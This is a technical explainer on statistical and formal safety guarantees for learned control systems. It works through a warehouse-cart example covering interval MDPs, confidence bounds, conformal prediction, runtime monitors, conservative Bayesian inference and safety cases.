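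In a separate comparison, better intervals alone reduced the number of samples by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.44. That comparison assumed the hardest case, an event that happens half the time. Clopper–Pearson intervals help much more with rare events such as wheel slips.

### A simpler bound for a fixed number of steps

Sometimes engineers know only a bound on the model's error at each step. The *total variation distance* between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If the model's distribution over next states is within total variation distance e of the real one for every state and action, then the model's probability of any event over H steps is wrong by at most H·e.

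To see why, suppose the model and the real system run side by side with the same policy and starting state. While both are in the same state, one can pair their random outcomes so that they move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − e. They therefore separate at any given step with probability at most e, and within H steps with probability at most H·e. If they never separate, the event happens in both or in neither.

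With H = 100 and e = 0.001, the bound is 0.1. If the model gives a 2% chance of failure within 100 steps, the real chance is at most 12%. At 1,000 steps, the bound reaches 1 and is no longer useful.

The bound can be close to the actual difference. The previous section described a model that never fails and a real system that fails with probability 0.01 at each step. Over 20 steps, the bound is 0.2 and the actual difference in failure probability is 0.18.

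However, the H·e bound needs a very small e, which takes a lot of data to establish. Using Hoeffding's inequality to show that the probability of a yes-or-no outcome is within 0.001 of its observed frequency, at 99% confidence, takes about 2.6 million observations. An interval MDP usually makes better use of limited data. In the example with 1,000 logged steps, the model could be wrong by up to 0.049 per step, so H·e exceeds 1 after 21 steps. The interval MDP still gave a range of 0.10 to 0.30 over unlimited time, because its calculation accounts for where each error leads, while the H·e bound counts every error as if it changed the final outcome.

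### Robust policies from learned models

An interval MDP can also help to choose a *robust policy*, the one that performs best in the worst model the ranges allow. Suilen and colleagues tested such policies on small problems, including a grid with slippery floors, aircraft collision avoidance and a betting game. Their program alternated between collecting data and computing a new policy, and they ran each experiment 100 times.

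In one problem, the system must move along a chain of 30 states, and each failed move sends it back to the start. The best action advances with probability 0.95. After about five logged runs, two methods that learn ranges chose wrong actions, probably because of bad early estimates. Both found the best policy within about 100 runs, while UCRL2, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, needed more than 100,000.

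The experiments also compared each policy's predicted performance with its real performance. A model built from observed shares alone, without ranges, often overestimated how well its policy would perform. The methods with ranges usually underestimated it, as a safety guarantee should, with some exceptions.

The most successful method in these tests, which was the first to find the best policy in every problem, does not give a formal guarantee. It updates each range from an initial guess and can widen the range again if new data contradict it, but Meggendorfer and colleagues note that it cannot provide a stated confidence. A policy described as "robust" may therefore be one whose designers planned for the worst case within the ranges without proving that the ranges contain the true values.

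### Policies for environments nobody has seen

So far, the data and the guarantee have concerned the same environment. But a delivery drone flies in different weather every day, and its transition probabilities change with the wind. Schnitzer and colleagues certify a policy for days not in the data, provided that all the days come from the same distribution.

One method samples many environments and splits them into a training set and a verification set. It uses the training set to choose the policy. For each environment in the verification set, it learns an interval MDP and computes a lower bound on the policy's performance. The lowest of these bounds is the certified performance. The remaining *risk* is the probability that the policy performs worse than this in a new environment.

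The experiments used 300 verification environments for most problems and 150 for Firewire, a communication protocol, with up to a million simulated runs per environment. The overall confidence was 99%. The researchers then measured the risk on 1,000 new environments.

| Problem | True performance in the worst sampled environment | Certified performance | Bound on risk | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
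| Drone reaches its target | 0.711 | 0.710 | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| Aircraft avoids a collision | 0.595 | 0.590 | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| Semi-autonomous vehicle | 0.785 | 0.777 | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| Firewire (lower is better) | 0.195 | 0.197 | 5.5% | 0.4% |

The certified performance is very close to the true performance because a million runs per environment make the ranges narrow. The bound on risk is looser, and more runs would hardly improve it because it depends mainly on the number of environments. Even if the performance in all 300 environments were known exactly, the bound would be 1.5%, because (1 − 0.015)³⁰⁰ is about 1%. The published bound is higher because some of the learned ranges might be wrong.

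The observed risk is also close to the expected risk of about 0.3%. A new environment is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of 301, so it has a 1/301 chance of being the worst.

Engineers can certify higher performance, at greater risk, by ignoring the worst few environments. For the drone, ignoring five raises the bound on risk to 5.2%, compared with an observed risk of 2.3%. Ignoring ten raises the bound to 7.5%, compared with an observed 5.7%.

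These guarantees need a lot of data. With a real drone, 300 environments would mean 300 days of varied weather, and nobody could fly a million times on each day. The method is therefore most practical in a simulator, but then the guarantee covers only environments the simulator can produce.

### Ranges that vary independently

An interval MDP lets every probability take its worst value at the same time, even when that is impossible. Suppose a drone has to pass through two gates. In wind from the left, it passes the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.6. In wind from the right, these numbers are reversed. Either way, it passes both with probability 0.54. An interval MDP only bounds each probability between 0.6 and 0.9, so its worst case is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which would require wind from both sides at once.

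The assumption usually makes a guarantee more cautious, because the independent ranges include every real combination along with some impossible ones. The guarantee is no more cautious if the same wind makes both gates as hard as possible. The assumption can also affect the choice of policy, since a policy that guards against impossible combinations may take an unnecessary detour.

The result is cautious only if the ranges contain the true probabilities in each kind of wind. Suppose half the days in a log have wind from the left and half from the right, and the engineers combine all the data. The drone passes each gate on 75% of flights, so with enough data, both ranges shrink towards 0.75, which is the average over the two winds but not the true probability in either. The model then predicts that the drone passes both gates with probability 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, which is more than the true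 0.54.

Knowledge of the system can make the ranges less pessimistic. If 20 identical stretches of floor have the same slip probability, engineers can combine their counts and estimate one probability instead of 20. Schnitzer and colleagues use this technique, called *parameter tying*, in their experiments.

### Missing states and transitions

An event that never appears in a log can still happen. If the wheels had not slipped in any of the 1,000 trips, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the probability of a slip would be 0.53% per trip, or about 5% per shift. The engineers can calculate this limit only because they know slips are possible. If a pallet could block the lane but nobody included that state in the model, none of the model's probability ranges would account for it.

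Missing transitions matter most when a guarantee has no time limit. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coin tossed until it lands on heads. The probability that heads eventually appears is 1 if heads has any chance on each toss, and 0 if it has none. No finite run of tails can distinguish these two cases.

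Suilen and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the engineers already know which transitions are possible, and Schnitzer and colleagues do the same in their main method. Engineers who don't know this can instead assume a minimum probability for every possible transition. If the minimum is 0.01 and the lower limits for the observed next states add up to more than 0.99, less than 0.01 is left, so there can't be another next state. Kueffner and colleagues describe this rule and set aside part of the allowed error for it. The minimum has to come from knowledge of the system, because data cannot establish it.

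An evaluator should also look for transition probability ranges that start at zero but extend above it, because they leave open whether the transition exists. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives two ways to build an interval MDP from data. With enough samples, one method produces only ranges that exclude zero or are exactly zero. The other relies on Lipschitz bounds and can include transitions that never occurred in the data, so it may produce ranges that start at zero and extend above it.

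### Dependent data and changing conditions

The wheel-slip calculation treats the log as 1,000 independent trips. Suppose the trips were spread over 20 days, 50 a day, and both slips happened on the same wet day. If wet floors cause slips, the log contains only 20 independent observations of the weather, and one of those days had slips. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit for the share of days with slips is then 32%. A shift can include a slip only if its day does, so 32% is also an upper limit on the chance of a slip during a shift, compared with the 9% calculated from independent trips.

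The same problem arises in an MDP when the next state depends on something the model leaves out. The standard procedure treats each visit to a state as an independent experiment. This is correct only if the state includes everything that affects what happens next, so engineers could add the floor's condition to the state or estimate separate transition probabilities for wet and dry days.

A confidence interval also describes only the conditions that produced the data. If the tyres wear smooth after the log ends, the 9% limit no longer applies. Suilen and colleagues tested such a change by swapping the probabilities in the chain problem partway through. Only their method without a formal guarantee found the best policy both before and after the change, by limiting the weight of old data. They left the method based on Hoeffding's inequality out of this test because its guarantee does not apply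 when the probabilities change. Tests of the whole system can reveal such a change after deployment.

### Choosing and certifying a policy with the same data

Suppose engineers test 500 candidate policies on 100 trips each, and every candidate has a true failure rate of 6%. Each has a 0.2% chance of completing all 100 trips without a failure, but the chance that at least one of the 500 does so is 64%. If the engineers pick that policy and apply the Clopper–Pearson method to its perfect record, they conclude with 99% confidence that its failure rate is at most 5.2%, which is below the true rate. The method is valid for a policy chosen before the test, but here the engineers chose the policy based on its test results. If they divide the allowed 1% error probability by 500 to account for all the candidates, the limit rises to 11%, which is above the true rate.

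A synthesis loop is especially prone to this mistake because it tries candidates until one passes. The simplest way to avoid it is to certify the final policy on fresh data, as Schnitzer and colleagues do with their verification set.

An interval MDP is another solution when the guarantee concerns a single environment. If all its ranges contain the true probabilities, the worst-case bound holds for every policy, including one the engineers chose using the same data. The confidence applies to all the ranges together, so choosing a policy does not weaken it. The ranges must cover every transition that any candidate policy might use.

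*Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (2025) uses an interval MDP only as a rough guide for designing the policy, so the MDP's ranges don't have to contain the true probabilities. A separate mathematical result then certifies the finished policy directly from the data, which avoids some of the pessimism of worst-case ranges.

### Collecting data until the bound is good enough

Engineers often compute a bound, find it too weak, collect more data and try again. If they use the full 1% of allowed error each time, the final result no longer has 99% confidence, because every attempt is another chance to accept a wrong range. Kueffner and colleagues compare this to repeating an experiment until the result "looks right". They prove that if the allowed error is small enough, someone who checks an ordinary confidence interval after every new observation, indefinitely, is certain to see it exclude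 the true value eventually.

According to Kueffner and colleagues, this mistake invalidates the correctness proofs in most earlier work on learned MDPs, including the papers by Suilen and colleagues and by Badings, Romao and colleagues. They could not find a case in which the existing programs consistently failed, probably because Hoeffding's ranges are so wide. The practical effect may therefore be small, but a 99% confidence figure from these methods lacks a valid proof if the program kept sampling until the result was precise enough. The one earlier method with a sound proof had a bug in its program that divided the allowed error incorrectly.

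A simple remedy is to divide the error among the attempts, with 0.5% for the first, 0.25% for the second and so on, so that the total never exceeds 1%. Kueffner and colleagues recommend *confidence sequences*, ranges that remain valid however often someone checks them. Their implementation needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the earlier sound method, which they had corrected and improved for the comparison.

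The cart's engineers fixed the number of trips at 1,000 before they started, so their 9% limit does not have this problem. If they had planned to keep logging trips until the limit fell below 10%, they would have needed a confidence sequence to claim 99% confidence.

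## Testing the deployed system and watching its assumptions

The warehouse cart's proof covers every offset in the lane, but only if the cart's motion stays within 0.03 of what the model f predicts. Testing the cart on the warehouse floor needs no model. It uses the real wheels, sensor and software together, including anything the engineers left out of f, and shows whether the cart leaves its lane. However, it covers only the situations that occur during the tests. If the cart never strays more than 0.4 from the centre, the tests provide little evidence about how it recovers from 0.95, which the proof does cover.

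### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the cart completes 3,000 trips without leaving its lane. Its failure rate could still be above zero. If each trip independently fails with probability p, then n trips in a row succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that still gives a clean record a 5% chance satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 3,000 trips, p is just under 0.1%. The engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1% per trip, or about 1% per ten-trip shift.

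At 99% confidence, the same record gives a limit of 1.5% per shift, far below the 9% that the engineers calculated earlier from wheel slips. The two limits are compatible because the engineers used fewer trips and counted every slip as a failure.

Testing alone can't establish very low failure rates. To show that the cart fails less than once in a million trips, the engineers would need about 3 million trips without a failure, which would take 164 years at 50 trips a day.

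The bound also applies only to the cart as tested. If the cart fails and the engineers repair it, they have to start counting again. Each restart is another chance to get a clean record by luck, so they also have to divide the allowed error among the attempts, as in the previous section.

### Conformal prediction for whole runs

A pass-or-fail test ignores how close the cart came to failing. Conformal prediction uses measurements instead, and bounds how wrong a prediction is likely to be. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, apply it to whole trajectories, which are records of a system's states over a complete run. For the cart, the procedure could be:

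1. Choose a predictor, here the model f. If the predictor is learned, train it on separate data.
2. Record 99 calibration trips.
3. Give each trip a single score, the largest difference at any step between the predicted and the observed next offset.
4. Sort the scores and take the 95th smallest as the bound.

If the 95th smallest score is 0.018, then f is wrong by at most 0.018 throughout the next trip, with probability at least 95%. This works because the new trip and the 99 calibration trips come from the same distribution, so the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and in 95 of them it is no larger than the bound. In general, with K runs and an allowed miss rate of δ, the bound is the score whose rank, counting from the smallest, is (K + 1)(1 − δ) rounded up. A miss rate of 5% requires at least 19 runs.

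The method makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution or the quality of f. A poor model only produces a larger bound. It is important to use one score per trip, because errors at neighbouring steps are related and a bound that held at 95% of individual steps would probably fail several times in a long trip.

The 95% is an average over possible calibration sets and new runs, so coverage can be lower for a particular calibration set or in a particular situation. With 99 runs, about one set in 40 gives a bound that covers fewer than 90% of new trips. If 90% of trips are on dry floors and 10% on wet ones, the bound could hold on every dry trip and only half of the wet ones and still average 95%. The statistical method of NNV, the contest entrant mentioned earlier, also uses conformal prediction, according to Kaulen and colleagues, so the same caution applies to its verdicts.

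### When deployment differs from calibration

Conformal prediction can lose coverage if the deployed system behaves differently from the one that produced the calibration data. If the total variation distance between the two distributions of runs is 0.03, coverage drops by at most 0.03, so a bound with 95% coverage during calibration still has at least 92% after deployment.

The engineers can compensate by choosing a larger score. With 99 runs and a shift of at most 0.03, the 98th smallest score restores 95% coverage. If the shift could be 0.05 or more, no finite bound guarantees 95% coverage, however many runs they record, because all the new behaviour could fall outside what they recorded.

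Zhao and colleagues tested this in a simulator with five drones flying around 14 obstacles. The reference speed was 6 in the calibration runs and 5.9 in the test runs. Partway through each flight, a network predicted the rest, and the score measured how much the prediction overestimated the margin by which the flight would meet its requirements. In 50 repetitions, each with 500 calibration runs and 100 test runs, the ordinary bound fell short of the 80% target coverage, while the bound that allowed for the shift met it.

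Zhao and colleagues estimated the shift by comparing scores from both speeds. The speeds differed by less than 2%, yet the estimated shift was 0.14, which would make a 95% guarantee impossible. An engineer who already has hundreds of runs from the deployed system could calibrate on those instead. Without such runs, the size of the shift is an assumption, and an evaluator should ask what supports it. One could derive it from a bound on the model's error at each step, using the H·e rule from the previous section, but keeping the total to 0.03 over 100 steps allows an error of only 0.0003 per step.

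The controller can cause a shift too. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) points out that a new controller takes the system to different states, where prediction errors may be larger. It therefore calculates a separate bound for each small region of states, assuming that errors change little within a region.

### Guarantees for a family of distributions

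One can also seek a guarantee that holds for many distributions from the start, instead of correcting for a shift. Dutta, Caprio and colleagues (2024) do this for distributions of starting states in *Distributionally Robust Statistical Verification with Imprecise Neural Networks*. They train three small networks to predict a system's performance from its starting state. A verifier finds where the networks disagree most, and the program runs more simulations there and retrains the networks. After 20 rounds, the verifier finds the lowest predicted performance over the explored regions. Subtracting a safety allowance from this value gives a lower bound for every distribution in a stated family of mixtures of the explored distribution with any other.

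The method was tested on ten simulated robots whose starting states have between 4 and 47 dimensions. The table shows four of the robots. Each cell gives the share of test runs whose performance fell within the predicted interval, followed by the interval's width. The target share was 95%, and the test runs came from a different distribution than the calibration runs.

| Robot | Ordinary conformal prediction | Conformal prediction allowing a shift of 0.02 | Dutta and colleagues' method |
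|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 94%, 3.2 | 97%, 4.1 | 100%, 4.3 |
| Hopper | 97%, 2.9 | 98%, 3.3 | 100%, 2.5 |
| Reacher | 91%, 0.033 | 97%, 0.036 | 100%, 0.085 |
| Swimmer | 92%, 0.0028 | 95%, 0.0036 | 100%, 0.050 |

Ordinary conformal prediction missed the target on six of the ten robots, while the new method covered at least 99% of runs on every one. The new method's intervals were often much wider than those of the shift-tolerant method, up to 35 times as wide. The shift-tolerant method is therefore usually more informative for a user who can justify a small limit on the shift.

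There are two reasons for caution about the new method. Its proof assumes that training has minimised the networks' error measure exactly, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee. The tests also varied only the starting states, so they don't show what happens when the real robot moves differently from the simulated one.

### Many simulations and a few real runs

Simulations take fewer resources than real runs, but unlike real runs they give biased results. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) combines the two by repeating each real run in the simulator. The average difference between the paired scores estimates the simulator's bias. Suppose a robot averages 0.80 over many simulations, but in the paired runs its real score is on average 0.10 lower than its simulated one. The corrected estimate is then 0.70.

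Researchers tested the method on a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen objects, using 60 paired trials. For one control policy, the real trials alone gave a 90% confidence interval 0.187 wide, and adding 700 simulations narrowed it to 0.16. By their comparison, the simulations saved more than 25% of the real trials otherwise needed for that width.

The saving depends on how well the simulator predicts individual real results. For this policy, the correlation between paired scores was 0.72. For a second policy it was 0.59, and the saving was just over 20%. When the researchers left out the hardest starting position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulations did not help. Running more simulations can't make up for a poor simulator, because it doesn't reduce the uncertainty in the paired differences. The guarantee also requires the simulated and real objects to come from the same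 distribution. This was only approximately true, because the extra simulated objects came from a separate online collection. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same kind of estimate, with a simulator that reconstructs real scenes in three dimensions.

*Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) uses simulators to help estimate a real average. The method places imaginary bets against every candidate value of that average, starting with a stake of 1 for each. If a candidate is the true value, the bets against it are fair, and the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The method rules out each candidate whose stake reaches 20, and the remaining values form a range with 95% confidence. The simulators only help to choose the size of the bets, so bad simulators make the range wider but don't invalidate it. The range also stays valid whenever engineers stop testing.

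The zero-failure bound is a special case of this method. To test a failure rate of 0.1%, the tester bets the whole stake on success each time. A fair bet then multiplies the stake by 1/0.999 after every trip without a failure, so after 3,000 such trips the stake is just over 20 times its starting value. The method assumes that the real runs are independent and that conditions stay the same. Chen and Weng illustrate it only with synthetic examples.

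Simulations add little to either method when a system almost never fails. If all 3,000 of the cart's trips succeed, the results hardly vary, so a simulator can remove little uncertainty. Simulations are more useful for measuring average performance, such as how often a robot arm grasps an object.

### Turning assumptions into runtime checks

Tests before deployment cannot show whether the proof's assumptions will still hold next month, so a program called a runtime monitor checks them during operation. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, divide the assumptions of closed-loop proofs into three groups: where the system starts, how it moves and what its sensors report. The cart also needs a check on its program.

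| Assumption | Runtime check |
|---|---|
| The cart starts in its lane | The first offset is between −1 and 1 |
| Each step ends within 0.03 of where f predicts | Compare the predicted and observed next offsets |
| The sensor reports the true offset | Compare it with a second sensor |
| The program computes the 8-bit network correctly | Repeat some calculations on another machine and compare the integers |

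For the second check, the monitor records the offset and the steering command, uses f to predict the next offset, and compares the prediction with the next measurement. Suppose the monitor's own sensor is accurate to within 0.005. An error in the first measurement can shift the prediction by up to 0.005, and the second measurement can be off by up to another 0.005, so the observed difference is within 0.01 of the true model error.

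This gives two possible alarm levels. An alarm at 0.04 never sounds without cause, because if the observed difference is above 0.04, the true error must be above 0.03 and the assumption has failed, but it can miss violations. An alarm at 0.02 catches every violation, because the assumption must hold if the difference is at most 0.02, but it sometimes sounds when nothing is wrong. The cart's engineers choose 0.02. Their grid tests found errors of at most 0.01, which would produce observed differences of at most 0.02, so the alarm should rarely sound in normal conditions.

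The conformal bound of 0.018 could also serve as an alarm level, but it would show whether a trip is unusual compared with the calibration trips, whereas the level of 0.02 comes from the error that the proof can tolerate.

A monitor can be wrong about the world in the same way as the system it monitors. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that a monitor is valid only if it represents physical states correctly. If the cart's main sensor always reads 0.1 too far to the left, the predicted and observed offsets both shift by 0.1 and their difference stays the same, so a monitor that used only this sensor would never detect the error.

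Engineers can also derive runtime checks from the proof. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) illustrates this with a simplified car that must keep its position p above zero. Its controller chooses a velocity v at least every T seconds, and the proof yields the condition p + Tv > 0, which a monitor checks for each command. With p = 10 metres and T = 0.5 seconds, the monitor accepts a velocity of −10 metres per second, which leaves the car at 5 metres, but rejects −30, which could take it to −5. A fallback controller replaces the rejected command. The main controller can be a black-box neural network, because the monitor checks only its commands.

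This protects the car only if the environment model is right. Prebet and colleagues applied the method to a simulated highway and planned to check the environment as well. The simulator and their model disagreed in so many states that the full check would have switched off the protection most of the time, so they relaxed the check to test only whether the proof covered the current state. They also found that the simulator's "brake" command could make a car speed up. The command lowered a target speed, so a car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 got a new target of 15 and accelerated.

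### Missed alarms and false alarms

In theory, the cart's alarm at 0.02 misses no violations, but the monitor's sensor may be less accurate than the engineers believe. To test the monitor, they can create violations, for example by wetting the floor or fitting worn tyres, and measure the true error with separate equipment. If the alarm sounds in all 200 such tests, the zero-failure bound puts the rate of missed alarms below 1.5% at 95% confidence, but only for the kinds of violation they created.

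False alarms are easier to count because they occur in ordinary operation. Even a low rate can be a problem when violations are rare. If the assumption fails on 20 of 10,000 trips and the alarm also sounds on 1% of the others, there are about 100 false alarms and 20 real ones. Staff who find that five out of six alarms are false may start to ignore them.

Some monitors report the probability that an assumption holds. Ruchkin and colleagues combine two such monitors by multiplying their probabilities, so 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. They tested this on a simulated car that must climb a hill and an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. They scored each monitor by how often it gave a safe run a higher probability than an unsafe one. Guessing would score 0.5. For the car, the separate monitors scored 0.70 and 0.67, and the combination scored 0.78. For the underwater vehicle, the separate monitors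 scored 0.80 and 0.66, and the combination scored 0.82.

These monitors were sometimes overconfident, which leads to missed alarms. Squaring the combined probability removed the overconfidence for the underwater vehicle, but it increased the average gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency of safe runs from 0.11 to 0.24. For the car, squaring hardly reduced the worst overconfidence.

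### A fallback that is still within reach

An alarm prevents harm only if it sounds while the system can still reach safety. Suppose a car travels at 30 metres per second and can count on braking at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 90 metres to stop. The car ahead travels at 20 metres per second and might brake at 8 metres per second squared, which would stop it within 25 metres. The gap must therefore be more than 65 metres, plus a car's length. If the alarm sounds when the gap is 50 metres, full braking may not prevent a crash.

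For this reason, Prebet and colleagues' proof covers only starting states from which braking still avoids a collision. Before the monitor accepts any command other than braking, it checks that the car could still stop in time if it began to brake at the next decision.

The cart's fallback is to stop. Suppose the cart can drift sideways by up to 0.02 while stopping. The proof for the 8-bit network shows that the cart is within 0.94 of the centre after each step, not counting model error. If the step that triggers the alarm has an error of 0.03, the cart is at most 0.97 from the centre and stops within 0.99, still in its lane. The fallback works for errors up to 0.04. A sudden slip of 0.08 could take the cart out of its lane in the same step that triggers the alarm, so the monitor protects against gradual changes such as tyre wear but not against every slip.

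Predicting a violation gives the system more time to react if the prediction is fast enough. Zhao and colleagues' most direct method took about 0.05 seconds per check for five drones, while a variant that also shows which part of the requirement is at risk took about 3 seconds. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) instead uses a verifier that checks, while the system runs, whether a neural barrier function is valid throughout the region the system could soon reach. If the check fails or takes too long, the system must start its fallback before leaving the last region that passed.

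## From a conditional proof to an overall claim of safety

The engineers now have a proof, a limit on wheel slip, a clean test record and a monitor. A manager who must approve the warehouse cart wants to know how likely it is to leave its lane. The proof alone doesn't give that probability, because it covers only situations where its assumptions hold.

### Adding the doubt about the assumptions

Let F stand for a failure and A for the case in which every assumption holds. Since the assumptions either all hold or don't,

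P(F) = P(F | A) × P(A) + P(F | not A) × P(not A)

where P(F | A) is the chance of failure when the assumptions hold. Neither P(A) nor P(F | not A) can exceed 1, so

P(F) ≤ P(F | A) + P(not A)

The chance of failure is at most the chance of failure if the assumptions hold, plus the chance that an assumption is false. Suppose a proof limits the first term to one in a million, and the evaluator puts the second at 1%. The chance of failure is then at most 1.0001%. A stronger proof, with a limit of one in a billion, would still leave this total at about 1%, while halving the doubt about the assumptions would roughly halve it.

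The true chance of failure may be much lower than 1%, because a false assumption doesn't always cause a failure. If the engineers can show that the system fails in at most a tenth of the cases where an assumption is false, the second term falls to 0.1%. They would need evidence from outside the proof, such as tests on a wet floor.

Doubts about separate assumptions add up, just as the errors allowed for separate probability ranges do. Twenty assumptions with 0.5% doubt each can add up to 10% doubt overall, so a long list of assumptions can undermine a guarantee even when each one looks safe.

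The overall risk also depends on whether an assumption can fail anew each time the system runs. If the chance of a wheel slip is 9% per shift and shifts are independent, the chance of at least one slip in ten shifts is 61%. A bug in the verifier is either present or not, so a 1% chance that there is one stays at 1% over any number of shifts.

### Two bounds for the cart

If the wheels don't slip and the other assumptions hold, the proof rules out leaving the lane, so the first term is zero. The chance of a slip is at most 9% per shift, at 99% confidence. The overall bound is therefore 9% if the engineers take the other assumptions as given, or 10% if they have 1% doubt about them. The engineers should report the confidence level separately, because it is not another term in the sum.

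The road tests gave a limit of about 1% per shift, at 95% confidence. This lower figure doesn't make the proof a waste of effort, because the two limits apply to different events. The 9% is a limit on how often the cart could be in a situation that the proof doesn't cover. The 1% is a limit on how often the cart leaves its lane for any reason, including ones nobody listed, on trips like the tested ones. At the observed slip rate, the 3,000 test trips would have included about six slips, none of which took the cart out of its lane.

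For shifts like the tested ones, the manager can use the test figure. If the cart moves to a hall where it often starts near the edge of its lane, the manager has to rely on the proof instead. To apply the proof there, the engineers need only a new slip count and a check that the model error is still within 0.03. Multiplying 9% by 1% would be a mistake in either hall, because both are upper bounds on the probability of the same event.

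### The probability of perfection

A proof about software doesn't naturally produce a failure rate, since the reasoning behind it is either right or wrong. *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) instead uses the *probability of perfection*, the probability that a component will never fail in its intended use. Perfection is a stronger property than meeting a specification, because a component that meets a wrong specification can still fail.

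The idea is most useful for a system with a backup. Suppose a complex controller and a backup each fail on one demand in 1,000. It is tempting to multiply these and claim one in a million, but a situation that defeats one may well be hard for the other. Now suppose the backup is a simple verified program, and the assessor sees a 1% chance that it is imperfect. The whole system can fail only if the controller fails on this demand and the backup is imperfect. Whether the backup is perfect doesn't depend on which demand arrives, so here multiplication is legitimate:

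0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000

The result is cautious, because it treats an imperfect backup as one that fails whenever the controller does.

The assessor's doubts about the two parts can still be related, because a team that misunderstood the requirements for both could get both wrong. Littlewood and Rushby assign this a separate probability. If it is 0.1%, the total rises to about 0.101%, about a hundred times the earlier figure, and most of it again comes from doubt about the assumptions.

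This arrangement suits AI components because a network is hard to verify, while a monitor with a fallback can be very simple. The cart's monitor would not qualify because the engineers already know it is imperfect. It cannot stop the cart in time after a sudden slip of 0.08.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Tests can strengthen a belief in perfection. Suppose the engineers judge, from the proof and their checks of its assumptions, that there is a 90% chance that the cart never leaves its lane on a floor where its wheels don't slip. There is then a 10% chance that it sometimes does, and its failure rate in that case could be anything. They then run 3,000 trips on such a floor without a failure.

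Bayes' rule shows how to update the belief. Let θ be the initial belief in perfection, n the number of clean trips and p the failure rate if the cart is imperfect. The chance of failure on the next trip is

(1 − θ) × p × (1 − p)ⁿ / (θ + (1 − θ) × (1 − p)ⁿ)

Nobody knows p, so *conservative Bayesian inference*, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced in 2011, uses the value that gives the worst answer. If p were high, the tests would almost certainly have produced a failure, and if it were very low, failures would be too rare to do much harm. The worst value lies in between, here at about one failure in 3,000 trips.

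| Belief in perfection before testing | Worst case for the next trip, before testing | Worst case after 3,000 clean trips |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | no useful limit |
| 50% | 50% | 1 in 11,000 |
| 90% | 10% | 1 in 76,000 |
| 99% | 1% | 1 in 810,000 |

The benefit is greatest over long periods. With a 90% initial belief, the worst-case chance of any failure in the next 3,000 trips is 2.6%. With testing alone, the clean record rules out only failure rates above 0.1% per trip at 95% confidence. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance of a failure in the next 3,000 trips is 95%.

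One objection is that the 90% is a judgement. No one has counted how many verified components turned out to be perfect, and moving from 50% to 99% changes the answer by a factor of 75. The method's defenders can fairly reply that it needs only this one number, and that an assessor can publish a table like the one above instead of a single row. But a table only makes the judgement visible and adds no evidence for it. In earlier cases, most faults in verified conventional software were in the specification or in unverified code, which suggests looking there for reasons to doubt the 90%.

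The assessor must also set the initial belief before seeing the test results, or they may count the same evidence twice. The future trips must resemble the tested ones. The belief in perfection falls to zero if the cart leaves its lane even once under the stated conditions.

### Recording the argument in a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured, documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe its usual form as claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. Part of the cart's safety case could look like this:

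| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of leaving the lane is at most 10% per shift | Assumption-doubt inequality | The three claims below |
| Without a slip, the cart stays within 0.97 of the centre | Proved bound of 0.90, plus 0.04 for 8-bit arithmetic and 0.03 for model error | Proof, quantisation bound, grid tests |
| The chance of a slip is at most 9% per shift | Clopper–Pearson limit at 99% confidence, for independent trips | Log of 1,000 trips |
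| The doubt about the other assumptions is at most 1% | Engineers' judgement | Sensor checks, derivation of the Lipschitz constant |

The last row of the table is the weakest. The table also doesn't show whether staying in the lane is enough to keep people safe. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, distinguishes *verification* ("did I build the system right?") from *validation* ("did I build the right system?"). A safety case needs both, and the proof contributes only to verification.

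Lee and colleagues explain why this practice, which comes from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, fits modern AI poorly. Engineers design an aircraft to a specification, but developers often discover what a large model can do only after training it, and there may be no agreed right answer to test it against. A firm may also change its model without telling the companies that build on it. The cart has only a mild form of this problem. If its engineers retrain the network, they need new evidence for the second row, but the slip log stays valid as long as the new network drives in much the same way.

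### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

The cart has a single task, and one equation describes its environment. Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees of the same form for far more capable systems, possibly including ones more intelligent than people. Under their proposal, a *guaranteed safe* system needs a world model that describes how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a guarantee linking the two. The guarantee may be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that converges with more computation. The world model has to include every future effect that matters to the specification, and should overestimate the range of possibilities where feasible.

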